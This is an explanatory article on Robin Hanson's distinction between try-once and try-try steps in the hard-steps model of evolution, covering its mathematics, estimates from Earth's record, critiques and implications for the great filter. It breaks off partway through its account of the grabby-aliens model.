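# Try-once and try-try steps in Robin Hanson's hard-steps model of evolution

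## The hard-steps model and its two kinds of step

The hard-steps model is a statistical model of how intelligent life arises on a planet. It treats the path from dead matter to a species like humans as a series of steps that must happen before the planet stops being habitable. Examples include the first cells, complex cells and large brains. Some of these steps are so unlikely that most planets never get past them. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter introduced the model in 1983, and the economist Robin Hanson has worked on it since at least 1996.

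Hanson divides the unlikely steps into two kinds. A planet can attempt a *try-try* step repeatedly for as long as it stays habitable, with the same chance of success in every century. It gets only one chance at a *try-once* step, and if it fails, it can never get past that step. Either kind can make intelligent life rare, but only try-try steps use up time, so the two kinds affect the dates in a planet's history differently.

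### Why an early start proves little

Life appeared on Earth early. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, put the delay at about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, out of a habitable window of about 5.4 billion years. It is tempting to infer that life starts easily. Hanson made the doubt about this inference the title of a 1998 paper, *Must Early Life Be Easy?*

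The difficulty is an observation selection effect, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where every step towards observers succeeded. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) illustrated this with a barn where wheat is disappearing and the culprits are either mostly mice or almost entirely rats. An investigator catches a mouse in an ordinary mousetrap, which is too small for a rat. Unless mice are very rare, the trap would have caught one on either theory, so the catch is little evidence that the culprits are mostly mice.

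Life on Earth is like the mouse. Observers first examine their own planet, which has life on it whether life arises on most habitable planets or on almost none. Carter concluded that the presence of life on Earth therefore cannot show whether life is common or rare. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random from those nearby, would be evidence that life is common.

Carter then used a date as evidence. Nuclear physics fixes the Sun's lifetime at roughly 10 billion years. Biology fixes how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers, and there is no obvious reason for the two figures to be close. Yet humans turned up when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about halfway through. If evolution typically needed far less time than that, observers should mostly find themselves near much younger stars. If it typically needs far more, most planets fail, and the few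 that succeed must do so inside the window because they have no other time to do it in. Carter preferred the second reading and inferred that the chain contained "at least one but probably not more than two" highly improbable links. (The count has since gone up, mainly because climate research shortened the Earth's remaining habitable time.)

"Improbable" here always means improbable in the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with a dozen. A try-try step is likewise *easy* if its expected time is much shorter than the planet's window and *hard* if it is much longer.

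### Five locks in an hour

This leaves a puzzle, which Hanson (1996) raised in *The Great Filter*, a message to a mailing list. If a step has an expected time of many trillions of years, why did it happen on Earth within a few hundred million years of the step before it?

Hanson (1998) illustrates the answer with an example in *The Great Filter*, an essay that grew out of the same work. Someone has one hour to pick five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials of ten numbers each. At about a thousand guesses an hour, the expected time to open each lock ranges from a hundredth of an hour for the first to a hundred hours for the last. By a rough calculation, the chance of opening all five within the hour is about one in ten thousand. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes on average in the attempts that succeed.

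| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time in successful hours |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about their usual time. The five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, and in the successful hours it takes no longer. The reason is that an hour is a tiny part of the time either lock normally needs. Within that hour the lock is about as likely to open at one moment as at any other, so making it harder lowers the chance at every moment by the same factor. This thins out the successes without moving them later. (The three-dial lock, whose expected time equals the whole window, falls in between.)

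We can add a sixth lock with one dial, which jams for good after one wrong guess and ends the attempt. The guess takes a few seconds and is wrong nine times out of ten, so successful hours become ten times rarer, about one in a hundred thousand. Whether the guess is right doesn't depend on how long the other five locks took, so the averages in the table stay the same. The sixth lock is a try-once step. An observer who saw only the timings of a successful hour could not tell whether the jamming lock had one dial or six.

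### The rule behind the locks

The derivation of the general rule starts with a single try-try step whose expected time is a. The chance that it succeeds within time t is 1 − e^(−t/a), which is very nearly t/a when t is much shorter than a. In another message headed *The Great Filter*, from the same month in 1996, Hanson gives the example of a step with an expected time of a trillion years, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening within a billion years.

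Next, put n hard steps in order, with expected times a₁ to aₙ, in a window of length T. The probability density for any particular set of durations is close to 1/(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ), whatever the durations are, because none of the exponential curves has had time to fall. So every way of fitting the steps into the window is about equally likely. The chance of finishing is this constant density multiplied by the volume of all the combinations that add up to less than T. With two steps the combinations fill a right-angled triangle with two sides of length T and area T²/2. With three they fill the corner of a cube, with volume T³/6, and with n the volume is T^n/n!. Hence:

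chance of finishing ≈ T^n / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Try-once steps multiply this by their probabilities of success. A *delay* step, which takes a roughly fixed time and then succeeds, only uses up part of the window. If the delays add up to D, T − D replaces T. Easy try-try steps also add about their expected times to D.

The timings follow from the same fact. If every way of fitting n steps into the window is equally likely, then a successful history is like a line of length T − D with n points dropped on it at random. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and nothing distinguishes one piece from another, so each has the same average length:

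average gap = (T − D) / (n + 1)

The last piece is the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The expected times a₁ to aₙ no longer appear in the result, and the try-once probabilities were never part of the calculation.

These are averages over many successful planets, and any one planet can differ a lot from them. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap is about 85% of its mean, so quite unequal gaps in a single history are unsurprising under the model.

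### What the two kinds do to the numbers

The table shows how the results change with the kind of step when T is 5.4 billion years, the figure Hanson and colleagues use for Earth, and the path to intelligence has five unlikely steps. The last column gives the factor by which the chance of finishing rises if the window doubles.

| Unlikely steps | Delay (billion years) | Average gap (billion years) | Effect of doubling T |
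|---|---|---|---|
| Five try-try | 0 | 0.90 | × 32 |
| Three try-try, two try-once | 0 | 1.35 | × 8 |
| Five try-try | 1.9 | 0.58 | × 106 |
| Three try-try, two try-once | 1.9 | 0.88 | × 16 |
| Five try-once | 0 | none | × 1 |

If two of five try-try steps are changed to try-once steps, the average gap between the remaining three grows from 0.9 to 1.35 billion years. A delay shortens the gap, so the two effects can cancel. For example, three try-try steps, two try-once steps and a delay of 1.9 billion years give an average gap of 0.88 billion years, too close to distinguish from the 0.90 given by five try-try steps with no delay. We therefore can't work out how many steps of each kind there were from the average gap without some independent estimate of how long the delays lasted.

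The last column matters for where one should expect to find intelligent life. Doubling the window helps a great deal when there are many hard try-try steps, and even more when a fixed delay takes up part of a short window. It doesn't help if every step is try-once. Doubling the number of planets doubles the expected number of successes in every row.

If the origin of life was one of five hard try-try steps, with no delays, it would take 0.9 billion years on average, but 0.4 billion years or less in about 32% of successful histories. If the origin was easy, a start that early would be close to certain. Life's early start therefore favours an easy origin over a hard try-try one by a factor of three at most, whether the hard origin's expected time was a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion. The early start is no evidence against a try-once origin, because a try-once step happens promptly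 or never, so even if life started on only one planet in a trillion, it would start early there.

### Delays, enabling conditions and combinations

Real histories involve more than try-try and try-once steps. Hanson's post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which has an addendum from February 2025, also lists "delay" and "enable". An enabling condition is a change in the surroundings without which a step cannot begin. Oxygen is an example of both. Its build-up in the atmosphere may have been delayed by the slow oxidation of iron in the oceans, and once there was enough of it, it enabled kinds of life to spread that could not have done so before.

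An enabling condition is just a delay in the formula if it arrives on a fixed schedule and nothing else can make progress until then, but it acts as a further try-try step if it depends on a rare random event. In his 1998 essay, Hanson treats the spread of multicellular life in the second way, as a "double" step in which a biological innovation created a potential that went unused until the environment changed in a suitable way.

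Hanson notes in the later post that a long run of easy try-try steps also looks like a delay. A hundred easy steps averaging ten million years each take about a billion years in total. The random variations mostly average out, leaving a standard deviation of only about a hundred million years, so in the record the whole run would look like a process with a fixed length.

Delays and try-once steps can also combine. Hanson and colleagues consider a planet on which life dies out unless it develops something in time, such as a way to regulate the climate within its first billion years. They model this as a delay followed by a try-once step. If the other hard steps can go on in parallel, the combination has nearly the same effect as one extra try-once step.

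A single step can also count as more than one try-try step. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson imagines that evolution must produce a species with a particular combination of eyes, hands, stomach and so on. Each part has a menu of available designs, which grows steadily as random new designs appear. The chance that the right stomach is on its menu by time t grows in proportion to t. The chance that the right stomach and the right eye are both available grows as t², and with a third menu it grows as t³.

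This leads to a more general rule. Give each step a power nᵢ, such that its chance of completion within time t grows as t to the nᵢ. A try-once step has power 0, a hard try-try step has a power of about 1, and a try-menu-combo step has a power equal to the number of menus. For steps in sequence the powers add, so the chance of finishing the whole path grows as T^n with

n = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …

A step of power m then takes on average m/(n + 1) of the available window. For example, four ordinary hard steps and one three-menu combination step give n = 7. In a window of 5.4 billion years, the ordinary steps would average about 0.68 billion years each and the combination step about 2 billion. Hanson notes that a combination step should usually take longer than half a billion years, which makes it awkward to explain the many developments of the last half-billion years as the visible part of one.

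It is unclear whether nature contains any steps of this sort. One reader replied to the post that an animal's existing digestive system limits which kinds of stomach its descendants can evolve. The mathematics holds either way, because the rule for adding powers applies to any step whose chance grows as a power of time.

### How far the simple model can be trusted

Much of the result holds even if the success rate is not constant. It depends on how a step behaves in the early part of its expected time, because a hard step on a successful planet never gets beyond that part. Carter argues that rates that vary cancel out of the formula for the average dates, and that the random scatter is so large that a more refined treatment would hardly be worth the trouble. According to Hanson and colleagues, the T^n rule also holds when one adds up planets with different amounts of living matter or different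 metabolic rates.

A more serious objection is that the model assumes a single sequence of steps, when evolution could have reached intelligence by many branching routes. According to Hanson's summary in *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended the equal-gap result to trees of possible paths, in which several processes compete at each fork and the first to succeed determines which branch is followed. In *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), Aldous concludes that the branching objection "has no force", but he calls the wider theory highly speculative and describes several other objections to it.

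Hanson and colleagues point out that a model of this form was used in 1953 to explain cancer. Each cell corresponds to a planet, and the organism's lifespan to the window. A cell turns cancerous only after collecting several mutations, typically six or seven in humans, each with an expected time much longer than a life. Almost no cell collects them all, but a human body has some 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. Researchers have confirmed the power law in the timing of the disease. The model is easier to check for cancer because there are so many cells and patients to observe, while the evolution of intelligence has only one known success.

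### Who drew the distinction, and when

The idea of a one-chance step predates the term "try-once". In the mailing-list message of August 1996, Hanson described steps "of the 'if you don't succeed at first, try try again' variety" and distinguished them from "discrete" steps. He made the same division more carefully in the 1998 essay. A "trial and error" step is a search in which failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. A "discrete" step must succeed within a short period, and "failure then implies failure forever after". Hanson's example of a discrete step was a solar system of the right type, which a planet either has from the start or never gets.

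In 1998, however, discrete steps had a minor role. Hanson placed one at the start of the path, getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star, and one at the end, humanity either succeeding or destroying itself. All the hard biological steps in between were trial-and-error steps, and the timing results applied only to those.

The names "try-try" and "try-once" come from Hanson's blog posts of late 2020. James Cambias was discussing the "Try-Try" filter by 4 December of that year. His *Son of Great Filters* (Cambias 2020) contrasts molecules that can keep colliding until one copies itself with a star system that has too little metal to form rocky planets. Along with the names, Hanson introduced the idea that steps within biology could also be try-once. An early outcome such as the genetic code may lock in and prevent alternatives from getting started. The 2021 paper by Hanson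 and colleagues in the *Astrophysical Journal* then added both terms to the formal model.

Carter's version excludes try-once steps. The 2007 paper defines a hard step as one that would happen sooner or later given unlimited time, and a planet that has failed a try-once step can never pass it, however much time it has.

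## Judging from Earth's record which kind a step was

Carter could count hard steps from dates alone because his model had no try-once steps. In Hanson's model, one can still estimate the number of hard try-try steps by listing the candidate steps with their dates, subtracting any delays, and comparing the remaining gaps with the time the planet has left. Try-once steps don't affect the gaps, so identifying them requires judging whether a failure at each candidate step would have been permanent.

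### Candidate steps and their dates

Researchers disagree about which events belong on a list of steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compares eight published lists of two to ten steps each. Only the origins of life and of *Homo sapiens* are on all eight. Six include the origin of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The dates below come from that paper, from *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) and, for animals, from Carter.

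| Candidate step | Date (billion years ago) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | at least 3.5, perhaps 4.1 | Fossil microbes; carbon isotopes |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | at least 2.2 | Lasting rise of oxygen in the air |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.6 to 1.9 | Fossils; molecular clocks |
| Sexual reproduction | at least 1.2 | Fossil red algae |
| Animals | about 0.6 | Fossils |
| Human intelligence | about 0 | Fossils; oldest artwork |

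Most of these dates are minimum ages, because a fossil shows only that something existed by then. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the oldest eukaryote-like fossils.

### Counting the try-try steps

In the hard-steps model the average gap is (T − D)/(n + 1), so a single observed gap gives a rough estimate of n:

n ≈ (T − D)/gap − 1

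Hanson and colleagues apply this to two durations, assuming a window of 5.4 billion years and no delays. The roughly 1.1 billion years that complex life has left give n = 3.9. The 0.4 billion years before life appeared give n = 12.5, with a range of 5.7 to 26 because that date is uncertain. They settle on a middle estimate of at least 6 and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. The estimate of 12.5 is valid only if the origin of life was itself a hard try-try step, because an early origin that was easy or try-once would not be evidence about n.

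Subtracting delays lowers both figures. In a December 2020 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that the build-up of oxygen caused a delay of 1.9 billion years. Subtracting it reduces 3.9 to 2.2 and 12.5 to 7.8. But eukaryotes and sex both appeared during those 1.9 billion years. If either was a hard step, evolution was making progress while the oxygen built up, and subtracting the whole period removes too much.

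Other published counts are similar. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, gives a best guess of four and an upper limit of ten. Carter assumes a window of about 6 billion years, five sixths of which have passed. On average, the last of n hard steps happens n/(n + 1) of the way through the window, so five sixths suggests five steps. Carter prefers six if life began on Mars, and allows a range of four to eight.

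Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fix the number of steps at four (life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence) and estimate how long each typically takes. Starting from a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, they conclude that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates can't be used to distinguish a very hard step from a still harder one, so how far the estimates exceed the window depends on the prior. They also assume that all four steps are try-try, so their result isn't evidence that they are.

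### How little one planet can show

These estimates look more precise than they are. Among planets that finish n hard steps within the window, the share that have finished by a fraction x of it is x^n. The probability density for finishing with a fraction r left is therefore n(1 − r)^(n−1). For the Earth r is about 0.20, which gives the following likelihoods:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
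|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Four or five steps fit Earth's record best, but only twice as well as one step or twelve. Someone who thought one step and four steps equally likely beforehand should now favour four by two to one, which is a small shift. Including the 0.4 billion years before life, and assuming that life's origin was a hard try-try step, moves the best fit to six or seven steps. Even then, three steps fit about half as well as the best number, and twelve about 60% as well.

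The estimator T/(time left) − 1 also has an infinite expected value. Imagine many planets that all had the same number of hard steps, each with an observer who applies the formula. Observers who appear shortly before their planet's window closes get enormous answers. Roughly half as many planets have between 1% and 2% of the window left as have between 2% and 4%, but their observers get answers about twice as large, so both groups add about the same amount to the average. Each further halving of the time left adds about that amount again, so the sum never converges.

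A single estimate still has some value, but it can be far from the true number. If the true number is four, the median observer estimates 5.3, one in ten estimates less than 1.3, and one in ten estimates more than 37.

The end of the window is also uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that it is 0.8 to 1.3 billion years away, while the models that Mills and colleagues cite range from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If 4.3 billion years have passed and there were no delays, 0.8 billion years remaining would imply 5.4 steps, and 1.9 billion would imply 2.3.

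### Hanson's case for try-once steps

None of this bears on the number of try-once steps, so the case for them needs other evidence. In his 2020 post *Try-Try or Try-Once Great Filter?*, Hanson expects at least ten rather hard steps in all, because even the simplest known cells are so complex. If all of these steps were try-try, n would be ten or more, and he thinks other evidence counts against a power that high.

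Some steps seem to cluster, which is some evidence that they were try-once steps. By the dates in the post, simple cells began exchanging genes about 2.0 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared about 1.7 billion years ago and modern sex about 1.2 billion years ago. All three fall within 0.8 billion years, after almost 2 billion uneventful ones. Try-once steps can follow each other closely without any coincidence, but the evidence is weak because the gaps between try-try steps also vary a lot within a single history.

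Hanson puts more weight on the kind of planet we live on. The rate of a try-try step rises with the amount of living matter that is searching and with the speed of its metabolism. With n hard try-try steps, the chance of success is proportional to

(volume × metabolism × available time)^n

Observers should therefore usually find themselves on planets that score high on all three. The Earth does well on metabolism because it lies towards the warm inner edge of the Sun's habitable zone, although metabolism can vary little within that zone. It does badly on volume, since many planets have four times its radius and so sixteen times its surface area. If the volume of living matter grows in proportion to surface area, a planet that size would have about 17 million times the Earth's chance of completing the steps at n = 6.

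The Sun's lifetime is an even greater disadvantage. The smallest stars last 500 to 2,000 times as long, and there are 10 to 100 times as many of them. With six try-try steps (n = 6), a lifetime 500 times longer multiplies the chance of success by about 10^16. If every step is try-once, the longer lifetime makes no difference, but small stars still outnumber stars like the Sun. Try-once steps therefore reduce the puzzle of why we orbit the Sun rather than a small star, but don't fully resolve it.

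Hanson calls the result a "substantial" disconfirmation of a high n, though perhaps not an overwhelming one, and notes that unknown limits on habitability could explain it. The larger planets contain much more water than the Earth, and planets near small stars may have other problems. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead keep the hard try-try steps and predict that planets around small, dim stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues later proposed another explanation, that expanding civilizations fill the universe before advanced life has had time to appear around most long-lived stars. The test supports try-once steps only to the extent that both explanations fail.

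### Shutting out rivals and shutting out success

Hanson's proposed mechanism for try-once steps is the lock-in of early standards such as the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. Many innovations seem to have happened only once, and sometimes the reason may be a different effect, in which the first success shut out its rivals. Timothy Lenton and Andrew Watson suggested that the first cyanobacteria, the microbes in which oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, outcompeted other potential oxygen producers before those had evolved the necessary biochemistry. If so, life could keep trying on a planet where this kind of photosynthesis had not yet appeared, so the step isn't try-once, though it could be easy or hard.

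In a try-once step, a *failure* prevents any later success. The present genetic code has kept out all rivals, but the genetic code qualifies as a try-once step only if worse codes could also have arisen early on, entrenched themselves just as firmly over the whole planet, and made intelligence impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, describe a possible example. Genetic systems with a different number of chemical letters, or with "words" that aren't three letters long, may have been easier to derive from the available chemistry, but they might have slowed later evolution or limited how complex life could become. They call this speculative. The universal spread of one code shows that codes can lock in, but it is no evidence of how life would have evolved on a planet with a worse code.

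### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) question whether any of the usual candidates was improbable. One reason is that an innovation may look unique only because the other examples died out. For example, the chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a cyanobacterium that an ancient cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a one-off, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic compartments from a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. If its three known species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognize their fossils as a second origin.

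The other part of the argument is about timing. Mills and colleagues propose that each step could not happen until an enabling condition was met, and then followed fairly easily. They give conditions for all five of the most popular candidates, expressing oxygen levels as a share of today's.

| Step | Proposed condition | When the Earth met it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilizing impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 billion years ago | Signs of life by about 3.7 |
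| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Seas cooler than about 70°C | Disputed | Many climate models give early seas of 0 to 40°C |
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago | Oldest fossils about 1.65 |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% oxygen | Disputed | Some estimates have it met hundreds of millions of years early |
| Humans | 53 to 59% oxygen | About 0.4 billion years ago | Humans appeared within the last million years |

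There is good evidence that humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. The evidence is weaker on why the steps happened when they did. On these figures, eukaryotes appeared about half a billion years after there was enough oxygen for them, and humans appeared about 0.4 billion years after there was enough for humans. Other conditions, such as nutrients or temperature, may explain these delays, but so may a long evolutionary search.

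In one experiment that Mills and colleagues discuss, clusters of yeast grew larger with no oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27%. A little oxygen might therefore have held back large bodies for a time, although the single-celled ancestors of animals differed from yeast in ways that could matter.

In the formula's terms, this history has n = 0, and delays take up most of the window. Mills and colleagues still allow for try-once steps in the planet's starting conditions, such as its mass, composition and orbit, which either let oxygen build up or don't. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, a shorter account in The Space Review, the same researchers propose checking how often each innovation arose and looking for signs of the candidate steps on planets around other stars.

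### Is the even spacing a coincidence?

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied that any one of the known steps might have waited for an enabling condition, but that the pattern as a whole favors hard try-try steps. The steps are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time left for life on Earth. Hanson would expect both if the steps were hard try-try steps, and otherwise considers the match a "remarkable coincidence". In an addendum from February 2025, he notes that the final version of the paper mentions try-once steps but seems to treat them as modest, so something still ahead of us would have to explain why the visible universe is empty.

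The spacing is weaker evidence than this suggests. By Mills and colleagues' dates, the four gaps between the five popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is two to three times the shortest. The hard-steps model would produce four gaps within a factor of three of each other in only about one history in ten, so the record is more even than the model usually produces. Part of the reason may be that the events were selected for even spacing, since Hanson and Watson had both proposed it as a test of which events count as hard steps. The spacing also depends on which events are included. In 2020 Hanson used a different set, found three of the events bunched together, and wrote that the record "also isn't that much of a confirmation" of the model.

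The match with the time left is harder to dismiss, because Mills and colleagues' account does not tie the pace of oxygenation to the date at which the Sun makes the Earth too hot. But it is a single data point, and if the delays were equally likely to end at any point in the window, a fifth or less of the window would remain one time in five. A mixed history of one hard try-try step and 3.2 billion years of delays would also fit, since it predicts, on average, the observed 1.1 billion years left.

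### Dead ends and catastrophes

The try-once step is an idealization, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall model cases between it and the try-try step. In their model, a planet moves from state to state at random, at constant rates. They add dead ends, which a planet may fall into before it completes a step, and catastrophes that send it back to an earlier state.

Suppose a planet completes a step at rate λ and falls into a permanent dead end at a much higher rate θ. The chance that it ever completes the step is λ/(λ + θ), and the outcome is settled in a time of about 1/(λ + θ). If λ is 0.001 and θ is 100 per 5.4-billion-year window, the chance is about one in 100,000, and the outcome is typically settled within about 54 million years. For practical purposes this is a try-once step, even though the search continues at a constant rate until the planet gets stuck.

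Catastrophes can turn a try-once step back into a try-try step if they clear away dead ends faster than planets fall into them and leave real progress alone, because the search can then continue. So whether a bad genetic code would have been a permanent failure depends partly on whether anything could have wiped it out and let life start over.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) respond to Mills and colleagues by arguing that two transitions, to the genetic code and to symbolic language, were intrinsically hard. Each code is useless without machinery to interpret it but also helps to specify that machinery, so the two have to become established together. They conjecture that only a narrow path leads through each transition, and that evolution may settle into a stable but stagnant state if it misses that path. These are try-once steps if that state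 is permanent and covers the whole planet, and try-try steps if some lineages can leave it or others can still make the attempt.

Catastrophes that undo progress can make hard steps cluster in time. Suppose early life needs three hard steps before it can survive a large asteroid impact, and such impacts are frequent. Then it has to complete all three between one impact and the next. On planets where it succeeds, the three steps come close together, however hard each one was. Watson had argued that at most one of three early transitions, the origins of replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code, could have been hard, because they all happened within a few hundred million years. In Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model, all three could have been hard. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the hard steps also come closer together towards the present, so the last half-billion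 years could contain more of them than the one or two that earlier work allowed.

They also tested whether catastrophes could have delayed an otherwise fast evolution without any hard steps. They conclude that this explanation fits poorly, because eukaryotes took well over a billion years to appear in the oceans, where bursts of radiation from space would have done little harm.

The number of hard steps in Earth's past could therefore be larger than the dates suggest. Hanson accepted this in *Great Filter with Set-Backs, Dead-Ends*, a post from April 2022 that Panickssery reprints in *Our Past*. His mathematical intuition was that the extra steps would also raise the power n, to perhaps twelve instead of six. In the model, however, when catastrophes are frequent, each quiet spell is a fresh attempt at the whole cluster with the same small chance of success, so the cluster acts as a single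 try-try step and adds only one to n. A step that competes with a fast, permanent dead end adds nothing to n. In Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's example with six hard steps, frequent catastrophes that threaten early life give nearly the same dates as a model with four, and the chance of finishing grows roughly as T^4. An estimate of n from the dates can therefore be about right for the power but too low for the number of hard steps.

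## What step type implies for the great filter and expanding aliens

The dates in Earth's history can't show how improbable the steps were. Hanson's great filter argument roughly estimates their combined improbability from the fact that we see no alien civilizations.

### Dividing up the filter

Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and Hanson expects at least some technological civilizations to spread through space in the same way. They would rearrange asteroids, stars and eventually whole galaxies, which astronomers should notice. So far, lifeless physical processes explain what astronomers see. Apparently none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced an expanding civilization, so the chance that any one star does so must be tiny. The *great filter* is the sum of the obstacles that make this chance tiny, and humanity's prospects depend on how much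 of the filter is still ahead.

The hard-steps formula gives the chance of completing the past try-try steps. Multiplying that chance by the probabilities of the past try-once steps and of the steps still ahead gives the chance of completing the whole path. We can count each of these three parts in factors of ten and add them up. In his 1998 essay, Hanson suggests eleven steps averaging two factors of ten each, for a total of 22. Nine are hard biological steps, and the other two are the one-chance steps at the start and end of the path. The table compares this with two other ways of dividing the same total.

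| Past try-try steps | Past try-once steps | Still ahead | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 1 in 10^20 |

Humanity's chance is the same in the first two rows because it depends only on what is still ahead. We can't use the dates to distinguish these two rows either.

Hanson estimated that a try-try step supplies two factors of ten if its expected time is about 30 billion years. That time seems too short, because he compared each step with a typical gap of 0.3 billion years, and any one step can take longer than that as long as all the steps fit into the window. By the formula, nine such steps in a window of 5.4 billion years supply only about 12 factors of ten. To supply 18, or two per step, they would need expected times of about 130 billion years.

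It also matters how evenly the improbability is spread. In *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, an undated post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts the filter as at least 60 halvings and imagines 15 candidate steps, ten behind us and five ahead. If every candidate supplies four halvings, 20 are still ahead and humanity's chance is about one in a million. If a single random candidate supplies all 60, there is a two-thirds chance that it is already behind us. (The post already uses the word "try-try" and probably predates December 2020, so the term may be older than Hanson's posts of that month.)

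Hanson took comfort from an estimate that life on Earth had 1.75 to 3.25 billion years left, which implied only one or two try-try steps and so a lumpy filter. He and his colleagues later used a figure of 1.1 billion years, which implies more steps. But six try-try steps can still make a lumpy filter if one is far harder than the rest.

If life had started independently on Mars, the origin of life could not be a large part of the filter, whether that step was try-try or try-once, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead. Hanson therefore regards most evidence of extraterrestrials as bad news. In *Beware future filters* (2010), he calculates that if even a tenth of a 20-factor filter is ahead, humanity has less than a 1% chance of starting a visible expansion. He still thought almost all of the filter was most likely in the past, perhaps at the origin of life.

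### The steps still ahead

Hanson argues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that humanity now faces only try-once steps and short delays. If our descendants ever become visible across space, it will probably take them far less than a million years, while the great changes in Earth's past were hundreds of millions of years apart. A try-try step with an expected time of ten billion years has a one in 10,000 chance of happening within a million years.

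This argument is about what success would look like, so it doesn't rule out that humanity is stuck in front of a hard try-try step. But if civilizations in that position typically died out after a million years, about one in 10,000 would get past the step before dying out. Either outcome would come almost at once by geological standards, so the step would act as a try-once step, like the searches with fast dead ends that Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled.

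One reader of the post proposed adding "don't fail" steps, in which a civilization has to avoid a disaster that is unlikely in any given year. If the risk is 0.1% a year and the civilization takes 10,000 years to spread beyond the disaster's reach, its chance of avoiding the disaster is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. In the model, such a step is a short delay with a try-once probability.

It is harder to name a future step that is large enough. *Two Types of Future Filters*, another Overcoming Bias post, describes the easiest kind to imagine as a big external disaster, such as an asteroid that kills all life on Earth. In his 2010 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that refuges would protect against most such risks, though not against a totalitarian world government that stops growth. Any candidate has to stop nearly every civilization. If only one in a million civilizations at our stage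 avoided nuclear war or ecological collapse, that would account for six factors of ten and leave 16 to explain. The candidate also has to stop whatever comes afterwards, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would itself count as a visible civilization.

### If the past had no hard try-try steps

If evolution had no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues propose, try-try steps contribute almost nothing to the filter. Hanson replies that the filter must then come from very large try-once steps. He points out that their published paper expects detectable technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If so, almost the whole filter lies between a civilization like ours and a visibly expanding one, as in the last row of the table.

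Mills and colleagues allow for try-once steps in a planet's starting conditions, so planets that are Earth-like in the relevant ways might be extraordinarily rare. That could keep the filter in the past without hard try-try steps, but such planets would have to be much rarer than astronomers have reason to think. In a 2022 review of the grabby-aliens paper for the website Centauri Dreams, Dave Moore judges that planets like the Earth may be uncommon but don't look vanishingly rare.

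Hanson acknowledges that visible expansion may also be impossible. Travel between stars could be much harder than it looks, even for tiny machines, or the best ways to use a star might leave its appearance unchanged. Explanations of this kind put the filter ahead of us without threatening our survival. Others have suggested that advanced civilizations lose interest in growth. Hanson objects in his 1998 essay that this would have to hold almost without exception, because a few dissenters who expanded would end up controlling most of the territory.

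### The grabby-aliens model

The 2021 model of Hanson and colleagues assumes that visible expansion is possible and estimates how often it happens. A *grabby*, or loud, civilization expands in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only where it meets another grabby civilization. A civilization that sees an empty sky, as ours does, can't arise inside that space. *Quiet* civilizations either don't expand, don't last, or don't visibly change their surroundings. The model uses three numbers to describe the whole pattern of grabby expansion.

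- **The power n.** The chance that a grabby civilization has begun in a given region by time t after the Big Bang grows as t^n. The model uses the estimate from Earth's record, 6 with a range of 3 to 12.
- **The birth rate.** Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization, which fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.
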